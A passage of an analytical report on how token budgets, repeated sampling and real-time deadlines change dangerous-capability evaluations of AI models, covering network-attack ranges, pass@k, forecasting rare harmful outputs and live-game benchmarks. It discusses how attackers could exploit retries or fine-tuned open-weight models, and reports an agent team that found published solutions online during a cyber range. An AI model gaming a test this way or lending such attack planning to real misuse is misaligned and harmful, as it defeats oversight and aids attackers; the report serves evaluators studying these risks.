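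GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The two models were equally reliable on this range, but the newer one was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. A cap of $200 per run would have hidden their equal reliability, because GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half of its runs.

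The median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs must have used at least that many, so a 50-million-token cap would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the average price per token was the same for that run as for the median run, it used about 22 million tokens. With a 10-million-token cap, GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore probably have scored zero out of 12.

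GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. These failures therefore don't establish that Sol can't carry out the attack. However, if Sol had as much time and as many tokens as the newer models needed, the difference in results would mostly reflect the models rather than the budget.

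Run length also affects how an evaluator can organise a test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before its release. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours each would take about 185 hours one after another, nearly twice the time available, so AISI must have run many in parallel. An evaluator with one rate-limited connection might have completed only a few in that time.

### What Zero Energy leaves out

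Some conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

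A configuration mistake also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. A full attack from outside would probably take more tokens than AISI recorded. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

The most important omission is that no person or AI system monitored the network and responded to the attack, although the network did run automated security software. A security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack and cut off the model's access. The test doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could avoid detection or adapt once defenders began to respond. A larger token budget might not help if the model had only an hour before defenders shut it out.

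The models may also have done worse because they had no internet access and no human to guide them. The small size of the network could have made the task harder or easier, since it gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better scaffolding or larger budgets could improve them.

Even with these limits, the test provided evidence for a real decision. One of OpenAI's criteria for its Critical threshold is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. A range test capped at 10 million tokens would probably have found no successful attacks, and its results could have been used as evidence against the rating.

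### Whether the gains run out

Ruiloba Portilla seems to reach the opposite conclusion in an August 2026 analysis of scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. The analysis groups models by the half-year in which they were released and compares their scores with the number of tokens they used. In every group, scores rise at first as token use increases, then level off or fall.

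Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diminishing returns. AISI's results also show diminishing returns, in that each additional token helps less than the one before. But the gain from each doubling of the token budget stays about the same, so an attacker with a large budget can keep benefiting.

Ruiloba Portilla makes the stronger claim that performance eventually stops rising. But the supporting curves group results by the number of tokens used and average the ten best scores in each group, rather than following individual models as their budgets increase. Different parts of a curve may therefore come from different models. Some models use many tokens because they are inefficient. If these models dominate the high end, the curve will level off or fall even if a better model would have improved with the same number of tokens.

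The analysis covers two open-weight OpenAI models, each at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Their scores usually rose with more tokens, but three settings are too few to locate a plateau, and neither model was among the most capable.

The amounts of compute also differ greatly. Ruiloba Portilla's less heavily trained models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, which is probably the total for its 198 questions, or about 8,000 tokens per question. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 9,000 times as many tokens on a single task as those models used per question, though most were presumably input that the model reread. A plateau on short questions is therefore weak evidence of whether another 10 million tokens would help a model attack a network.

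How much capability a larger budget reveals probably depends more on the task than on the number of tokens. A model answering an exam question without tools can rely only on its own knowledge and reasoning, so once it has settled on an answer, further thought may not reveal whether the answer is wrong. A model attacking a network can see the result of each attempt and use it in the next. AISI thinks that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in hacking, coding and mathematics.

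Both studies include Humanity's Last Exam, so they can be compared more directly on it. Without feedback on their answers, five of McFadyen and colleagues' six models levelled off somewhere between the usual 64,000 tokens and the cap of 5 million. This supports Ruiloba Portilla's claim that plateaus exist on question benchmarks, and shows that the usual budget was too low to find them.

The studies found that scores tend to plateau at larger token budgets as models improve. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally increased over time on most of the benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a budget large enough for one generation of models will be enough for the next.

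The studies differ more on how quickly newer models benefit from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved faster once they started succeeding, except on HealthBench. Ruiloba Portilla found that the gain per token did not change consistently over time. That result is weak evidence against AISI's finding that newer models gain more on long hacking tasks, because Ruiloba Portilla compared different models on mostly short questions.

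Neither study settles whether a model's performance has a limit that more inference compute cannot raise. Ruiloba Portilla argues that if the trend continues, the amount of training compute will set such a limit. That may be true, but on hacking tasks, all ten models that AISI tested would reach it only above 50 million tokens. Even larger budgets may help on software tasks. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

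### Biology and chemistry

Neither AISI study tested whether larger budgets improve models' performance on biological or chemical weapons tasks. The closest benchmark is HealthBench, which scores a model's replies in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, so a small budget might be enough for tests that depend on biological knowledge.

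The result is weaker than it looks, because the models hardly used the larger budget. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, before reaching the cap of 10 million tokens. The models also had no tools, so they could not look anything up or run software. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the flat curve could reflect limits in the models' knowledge, an automated grader that could not recognise further improvement, or a scaffold that did not suit the task.

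Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from extra reasoning on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology and chemistry as well as physics. This suggests that extra reasoning has a limited effect on answering short science questions. Planning a laboratory procedure is different because the model has to make many interdependent decisions, and one mistake can ruin the result.

Larger budgets may help less in biology than in hacking, because a model cannot check a laboratory protocol by running it. But models can do some scientific work entirely on a computer, such as analysing data or comparing the predictions of design software. This work gives the model feedback, so the benefit of a larger budget may be closer to the benefit in hacking.

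An evaluator therefore needs to test how the token budget affects performance separately for biology and chemistry, and perhaps for different steps within them. Before relying on a small budget, the evaluator should check that performance levels off even when the model has suitable tools and keeps working on the problem. A flat curve from a model that stopped after a few similar answers would not justify a small budget.

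## Whether one success in many attempts is a usable capability

A large budget can also allow many separate attempts at a task. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts. An attacker who can make 100 attempts without risk has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who gets only one attempt has a 2% chance. Only the first attacker could rely on the model, even though it is equally capable in both cases.

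Many attackers are somewhere in between, because each failure may alert a defender who ends the campaign. Call the chance of success on each attempt *p* and the chance that a failure ends the campaign *q*. After a failure that nobody notices, the attacker is back where they started, which gives

*chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + q − pq)*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding (*p*) and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack (*q*), the attacker has a 17% chance of ever succeeding. The table shows how this chance changes with *q*. The attacker stops after 100 attempts in the first row and has no limit on attempts in the others.

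| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success if *p* is 2% | Eventual success if *p* is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 98% |
| 1% | 67% | 81% |
| 10% | 17% | 29% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% |
| 100% | 2% | 4% |

When failures have no consequences, a more reliable model helps the attacker only a little. But if each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, doubling the success rate per attempt raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 17% to 29%. Planning for hundreds of attempts hardly helps, because the average campaign ends after eight or nine.

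### Estimating pass@k from a few runs

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^k gives pass@k for a single task, but evaluators don't know *p*. They know only that the model succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, and using *c ÷ n* in place of *p* gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard estimate avoids this bias:

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%. Using 20% for *p* would give 67%. The formula works only when *k* is no larger than *n*, and an estimate from ten runs is still rough.

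Developers have used different values of *k* for similar tests. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic reported pass@30 on capture-the-flag tasks and OpenAI reported pass@12. A model with a 2% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would score about 45% on pass@30 and 22% on pass@12.

### What repeated sampling achieves

Much of the later work on repeated attempts builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a study from Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind. The researchers generated up to 10,000 answers to each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Coverage kept rising across the whole range of attempts on most of the mathematics and programming tasks they tried. On one set of programming problems, coverage for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with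 10,000.

Repeated attempts could also make a weak model competitive with stronger ones. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair problems, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% and cost $39. An attacker who can easily check results might therefore prefer a cheap model and many attempts.

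*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) describe the diminishing gains from additional attempts with a power law that Schaeffer and colleagues explained. The share of unsolved tasks eventually falls in proportion to *k*^−b, where *k* is the number of attempts. The exponent *b* depends on how many tasks have a success probability close to zero. If *b* is 0.5, halving the number of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts.

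Coverage may also stop rising well short of 100%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Doubling from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

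Adding web search helped more than repeating attempts. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's records that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. An evaluator who runs the same scaffold a thousand times could miss an ability that appears once someone adds a search engine.

Some of the unsolved problems may have been impossible to score on. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A problem with a faulty answer key would appear beyond the model's ability no matter how often the model solved it, so GPT-5's true ceiling may have been higher.

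### Many short runs or one long one

Twenty-five runs of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 50 million. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with the smaller budget and 30% with the larger one. If each short run has a 5% chance of solving any given task, 25 short runs will solve about 72% of the tasks, more than one long run. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks with the smaller budget and never solves the others, 25 short runs will still solve only 5%.

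Real task sets usually contain a mixture. Some tasks may also need more than 2 million tokens, and no number of short runs will solve those.

In their June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of letting a model submit several answers within one run and of dividing a budget among several runs. The first two columns below show how many percentage points resubmission added to the success rate. The next two compare one run that used the study's full token cap with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

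| Benchmark | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
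| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

On the last three benchmarks, where models use tools, ten runs did better only when the total budget was close to the cap. Hacking tasks also involve tools and many dependent steps, so dividing a small budget between ten runs may leave every run with too little to make progress. The study did not test this directly, because its comparison left out the hacking tasks.

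The HealthBench gain may be partly due to grading errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grading model was strict and accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check. On HealthBench, it gave scores that were much too high about as often as scores that were much too low, and McFadyen and colleagues conclude that these errors cancel out. They are less likely to cancel out when a task counts as solved if any of ten runs succeeds, because one overrated answer can turn a failure into a success, while an underrated answer makes no difference if another run passes.

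Newer models gained less from dividing the budget among several runs, and some did worse. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison covers only six models. Resubmission also tended to help newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they solved more tasks with their first answer.

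Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting, compared with three on FrontierMath. Feedback let models keep searching after a wrong answer they might otherwise have settled on.

### Knowing which attempt worked

Best-of-n is a stricter measure than pass@k when someone has to choose one of *n* answers and only that answer counts. The two are equal only if whoever chooses always recognises a correct answer.

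Brown and colleagues found a very large gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it. With a small Llama model on a set of mathematics problems, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried choosing an answer by majority vote and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% of problems solved to 41.4%. The extra attempts produced correct answers to more problems, but the selection methods rarely picked them.

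An attacker can check code by running it, but can check a laboratory protocol only in the laboratory. A persuasive sentence is even harder to check because its effect depends on the listener. A fraudster can ask another model to rank ten possible replies, but has to use one to find out whether it is convincing.

Suppose a model writes 100 protocols, two of which would work, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. On average, the judge accepts 1.8 good protocols and 4.9 bad ones, so a protocol picked from those accepted has about a 27% chance of working. This is much better than the 2% chance without a judge, but far below the pass@100 score of 100%. If the model wrote 10,000 protocols at the same success rate, the judge would accept about 180 good ones and 490 bad ones, and the chance would still be 27%. Only a better judge, a better model or laboratory tests would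 improve the odds.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this argument in general and test it on programming problems. They let each model retry until its code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked the code against more thorough ones. Weaker models more often passed the ordinary tests with code that was wrong. As a result, some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

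Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts, because problems that take many attempts tend to be harder and more likely to yield a wrong answer that passes. If the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

The models in that study are old. Capture-the-flag tasks also have a nearly perfect verifier, because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. Real attacks have less reliable checks. An exploit that works on the attacker's copy of a program may fail on a target with different settings, and that failure may alert the defenders.

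Stroebl and colleagues distinguish between judges that rank answers and judges that verify them one at a time. A ranking always produces a winner, even if every answer is wrong, but a verifier can reject them all, which lets a cautious attacker wait or try again. An evaluator who uses a ranking to imitate a cautious attacker would therefore count failures that the attacker might have avoided.

Majority voting is a common way to choose among attempts when answers are short. The Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI used consensus@32, the most common answer in 32 attempts, for multiple-choice questions about biological risk. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it usually discards a right answer that appears only once or twice. In Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, one of eleven attempts at a problem in arithmetic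 geometry produced the correct answer. A vote could not have singled out that answer, because an answer with one vote can at best tie with any other answer given.

Human experts can choose more reliably, but they are expensive. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, needed thirty reviewers and a two-day meeting in October to grade the work of five systems on ten problems. It also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so submitting nothing was better than guessing. An attacker who needed experts to review every attempt would soon spend more on the experts than on inference.

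Models may need less of this help as they improve. With no human input during the test, GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven of the First Proof problems correctly for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on the same model, answered nine for $1,888. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores that counted any correct answer with scores that counted only the first or last. On some benchmarks, having a model choose among the submitted answers recovered much of the difference. A biological test that assumes an attacker cannot choose among a model's answers may therefore become too lenient.

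### A real ability or a patient evaluator

A rare success can be read as proof that the ability exists. If random guessing would almost never produce the answer, a single success shows that the model can put together all the necessary steps. Epoch AI argues that this makes reliable success by a later model more likely. In its crude illustration, a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If the next model got each step right 90% of the time, it would succeed in 35% of attempts.

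A rare success can also be enough by itself. Someone who finds a working exploit on the thousandth attempt can keep the code and use it again, at least until the software's owner repairs the flaw. The low success rate affects only how many attempts it takes to find the exploit. A fraudster who succeeds on one phone call has much less to reuse, because the next victim will respond differently.

The opposite view is that a rare success measures how long the evaluator kept sampling. Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would reach perfect coverage. Pass@k therefore provides little information about a model if *k* is large enough. When questions are easy to guess, *k* need not be very large, since someone choosing at random between four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.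 McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

Undisclosed attempts create a similar problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take up Tao's complaint that people announce AI's mathematical successes but not its failures, which leaves readers with "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark gives each system $300 per problem to attempt 68 open problems, and reports every result. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four systems solved none. Solving two famous problems would look much more impressive if readers didn't know about the other 66.

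Repeated attempts do not always produce a success within a realistic budget. Brown and colleagues gave a family of small models called Pythia 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems, and the models solved none of them. When a model succeeds where weaker models fail after the same number of attempts, the result depends on the model as well as the number of attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only if two runs solve it. This rule helps exclude luck, but it can also miss real danger. With five runs, a task that the model solves 2% of the time has only a 0.4% chance of meeting the rule, but an attacker with 100 attempts and no penalty for failure would probably succeed at it. The rule is reasonable for comparing generations of models, but it is too strict for ruling out an attack that someone can retry in private.

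For a release decision, whether one success in a hundred attempts counts as a usable capability depends on the attack. It should count now for finding software flaws, because the attacker can easily retry, recognise success and keep the result. Against a closely watched network, the same rate is mainly a warning about what the next model could do. For a biological protocol, the answer depends on how well the attacker can pick out the correct attempt, and a pass@k score alone doesn't measure this.

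### Forecasting successes that a test is too small to see

A model that never succeeds in a test may still succeed for an attacker who makes more attempts. If it fails all five runs of a task, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, at a 95% confidence level. If it fails all 100 runs, the rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 attempts without penalty would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

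Ruling out such an attacker by direct testing takes far more than 100 runs. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of at least one success is below 10%, the evaluator would need about 2,840 runs without a success. At AISI's average of $10 a run, testing a single task would cost about $28,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability of rare events from smaller tests. It measures how likely each of many different requests is to produce a harmful answer, rather than repeating one request many times. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of working. The paper then estimates how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

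"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports that the logarithm of the highest success probability among a set of requests roughly follows a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in 10^6 attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the best of 10,000 would work about once in 460 attempts, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. Developers could therefore use a test of 1,000 requests in which nothing went wrong to predict a problem that will appear when the public uses the model.

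To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the results on up to 90,000. Forecasts made from 900 requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 in 86% of cases.

Some of the other forecasts were badly wrong. Across all the test sizes, the forecast probability for the most effective request was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. A developer using these forecasts would still need a wide safety margin.

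The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to what they see. Each forecast depends on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unusual sample can skew it.

The method is harder to apply to long attacks. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a specific harmful answer in advance and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each token. This let them measure a one-in-a-million chance without generating a million answers. A 15-hour network intrusion has no single correct text whose probability an evaluator could calculate, and repeating it thousands of times would be very expensive. The evaluator could instead measure partial progress, such as how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes. But a model that reliably reaches step 30 may still be unable to get past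 step 31, so partial progress may not show how close it is to finishing the attack.

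## How performance changes when the clock keeps running

Large token budgets and repeated attempts help only if there is time to use them. An exam question or a capture-the-flag target stays the same however long a model takes. When the clock keeps running, more reasoning may improve a decision but also delays it, and the situation may change before the model acts.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express the difference as a change in how each action earns its score:

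*paused clock: total score = Σ R(a | c_t)*

*running clock: total score = Σ R(a | E_{t+Δ})*

The model observes the world at time *t* and responds after a time Δ with an action *a*, which the rule *R* scores. With a paused clock, *R* scores the action against *c_t*, everything the model had seen when it started its response. With a running clock, *R* scores it against *E_{t+Δ}*, the environment when the action arrives. *The World Won't Wait* gives an example from the game Snake, in which the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. A model chose to turn left, which was safe at the time, but took 824 milliseconds to respond. The snake had moved down a square by then, and the turn led it into a fatal obstacle.

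*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) points out that a paused test is a special case of a running one. In the paper's running version, the environment updates at a fixed interval, and if the model has no action ready, it updates anyway. If the interval is long enough, the model always finishes in time and the two versions are the same.

Which model does better can therefore depend on how fast the situation changes. Suppose a careful model makes the right decision 90% of the time but takes 10 seconds, and a quick one is right 60% of the time and takes 1 second. If decisions go out of date at a steady rate,

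*live success = chance of a right decision × 2^(−response time ÷ half-life)*

where the half-life is the time it takes for half of all right decisions to become useless.

| Half-life | Careful model | Quick model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 23% | 52% |
| 15 seconds | 57% | 57% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 59% |

### Paused and live scores in games

*The World Won't Wait* introduced RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game. (Tang and colleagues' *Realtime-Bench* is a separate benchmark.) Models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. While a model computes its response, the game continues with the previous action. Scores measure progress towards each game's target, and reaching the target scores 100.

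The researchers compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a "decision model" that scores predefined choices and took about half a second.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
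| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| **Average** | **43.9** | **1.51** | **28.3** | **13.51** |

GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when the clock was paused, but worse in all six when it kept running. An evaluator who used paused games to decide which model to test with the clock running would have picked the wrong one. Each score comes from only ten tasks, but a drop from 43.9 to 1.51 is too large to be chance.

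Speed alone was not enough for a high score either. StartLux 27B had the best live average of any model, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds per response. JevK5 4B responded in a quarter of a second but scored 7.42. Jev's score in Bird barely changed, perhaps because players of that game schedule wing flaps in advance, so a late response lowers the score less.

*ROAR* (2026), a benchmark of multiplayer shooting games, also found that every model's average performance fell under real-time constraints. As the time between game updates shrank, Gemini 3.1 Pro's shooting accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.23, and the rate at which opponents hit it rose from 0.31 to 0.89. The delays also changed which models had an advantage.

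*System1-Arena* (2026) reports that most agent benchmarks still pause the environment while the model responds. It instead measures each model's response time and builds the delay into the simulation. An evaluator could use the same method to test how a model would perform if it were twice as fast.

### Using tokens as a clock

Response times vary with hardware and server load, which makes live tests hard to repeat. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring time in tokens. In its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest setting to 4,000 at the fastest. Agents based on DeepSeek models were tested in three games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake among obstacles, and cooking with a partner.

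In games that kept running while the agents reasoned, a planning agent that reasoned for as long as it needed scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest game speed and 0.05 at the fastest. It tended to act on outdated information about the game. A reactive agent used a model without extended reasoning and chose a new action at every step. Time pressure hardly affected it, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, and it walked into traps because it took the nearest reward.

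The token clock measured generation time well. When Wen and colleagues compared it with real time on DeepSeek's own service, the relationship was almost perfectly linear, at 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, 4,000 tokens take more than three minutes, so the planning agent was failing at a pace that most people would find slow. During a phone call, it could generate about 21 tokens per second of silence.

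A token clock also records the same time for a fast model and a slow one if they write the same number of tokens. Wen and colleagues designed it to compare agents built on one family of models, and they warn against using it to compare families. The clock also leaves out network delay and the time needed to process input. These delays are small next to several minutes of reasoning but could use up much of a one-second limit.

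Cutting off a reasoning model at the deadline is a poor way to simulate time pressure. When Wen and colleagues did this, the reasoning model scored 0.01 because it usually had no valid action ready, while the model without extended reasoning scored 0.39. An evaluator should also try a lower reasoning setting or a faster model, as an attacker would.

### When a weaker but faster model wins

Kang and colleagues tested how much quality is worth giving up for speed. They used Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters and varied the numerical precision of the calculations. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can make a model up to twice as fast with little loss of quality. Using 4 bits can make it up to four times as fast but often makes its answers much worse, so they used 4 bits only in the parts of the model where it reduced quality least.

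| Task | Model | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter | 1.5B, 8-bit | 142 ms | −1.25 rating |
| Street Fighter | 3B, mixed | 195 ms | 5.99 rating |
| Street Fighter | 7B, mixed | 354 ms | 2.33 rating |
| Trading | 7B, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.94% a day |
| Trading | 14B, mixed | 713 ms | +26.52% a day |
| Trading | 14B, 16-bit | 1,302 ms | +17.20% a day |

In Street Fighter, a fighting game, the 3B model beat the larger and slower 7B model. The 1.5B model was even faster but made poor decisions. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds brought no benefit. In simulated share trading, the slower 14B model made money, while the faster 7B model lost money. Speeding up the 7B model increased its losses because it was making bad trades at better prices.

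The trading figures come from one day's prices for two companies' shares, and the simulation gives faster traders better prices by a rule that the researchers chose, so the figures are not forecasts of real profits. However, both tasks show that the best model for live work may be neither the most capable offline nor the fastest. An evaluator who wants to know the worst that an attacker could do live has to try several models and settings.

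### Preparing, planning and training for the clock

An attacker can also change how a model works to improve its performance under a deadline. Wen and colleagues ran two models at once. One planned continuously, while the other, a reactive agent, started near the end of each step, read the latest game state and the unfinished plan, and chose an action. Together they scored 0.58 at the fastest setting, compared with 0.05 for the planner alone, and 0.50 in the hardest games, compared with 0.15 for the reactive agent alone. They also outperformed either agent alone in a real-time test with six minutes per step.

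The slow model can also think before the clock starts. In *The World Won't Wait*, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average live score on the final test rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. The whole process cost $24.39.

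In a single round, instructions based on failures alone did not improve Jev's test score, but adding practice by both models raised it to 19.35. The finished instructions also roughly doubled the average score of StartLux 4B, though they made StartLux 27B worse at Tetris and Temple. This method needs a game that can be reset and replayed. An attacker with a private copy of a target's software can do much the same with it, so a live test that gives the model no chance to prepare may understate the danger.

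Schneider and colleagues instead trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with the clock running. Unlike in ordinary training, the game kept moving while the model reasoned, the model received new observations mid-reasoning, and the pace gradually increased. The table shows how often models won a version of the road-crossing game Frogger that they had not trained on.

| Tokens per game step | Trained with a paused clock | Trained to answer within each step | Trained with all three changes |
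|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model trained with a paused clock lost only when a car hit it while it was still reasoning, whereas the model that had to answer within each step lost only by making bad moves. The third model learned when to act quickly and when it had time to reason for longer.

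Schneider and colleagues also tested Wen and colleagues' two-model method, which averaged only 18% of the possible reward on the tasks kept out of training. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Wen and colleagues allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step and used much larger models. A planner running alongside a fast model may help when there are minutes to think but not when there are only seconds.

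The training study covers one small model and two simple games, so the gains may not carry over to real attacks. But the training needed only two high-end graphics processors. Someone who downloads an open-weight model could afford to train it for a particular live task, and a test of the original model would not show how well the trained version performs.

### Parallel attempts and faster responses

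Running several copies of a model in parallel fits a deadline better than longer reasoning does, but the system must still choose among their answers before time runs out. If each copy writes 100 tokens a second and the choice takes 0.3 seconds, a one-second limit leaves each copy at most 70 tokens. All the copies also work from the same observation, which goes out of date as they run.

Teams of agents also struggle to turn extra work into extra success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 about eight hours to attack a simulated company network containing 27 flags. A single agent captured 14. A team of agents that could communicate captured 19, but the researchers could verify only 14 of them because the team had found published solutions online.

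A model can also send several commands in one response. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a study of strategy games, allows this, so a model can, for example, move several units after a single wait. This helps only if the later commands still make sense when the game executes them.

Faster chips and serving software are the most direct remedy. *The World Won't Wait* measured these response times, which include network delay, in October 2026. The ranges span the six games.

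| Model | Average | Median | 95th percentile | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.52 s | 0.26–1.02 s | 0.44–2.63 s | 13.51 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 0.54–0.88 s | 1.19–13.64 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 2.61–5.43 s | 3.79–49.67 s | 2.44 |
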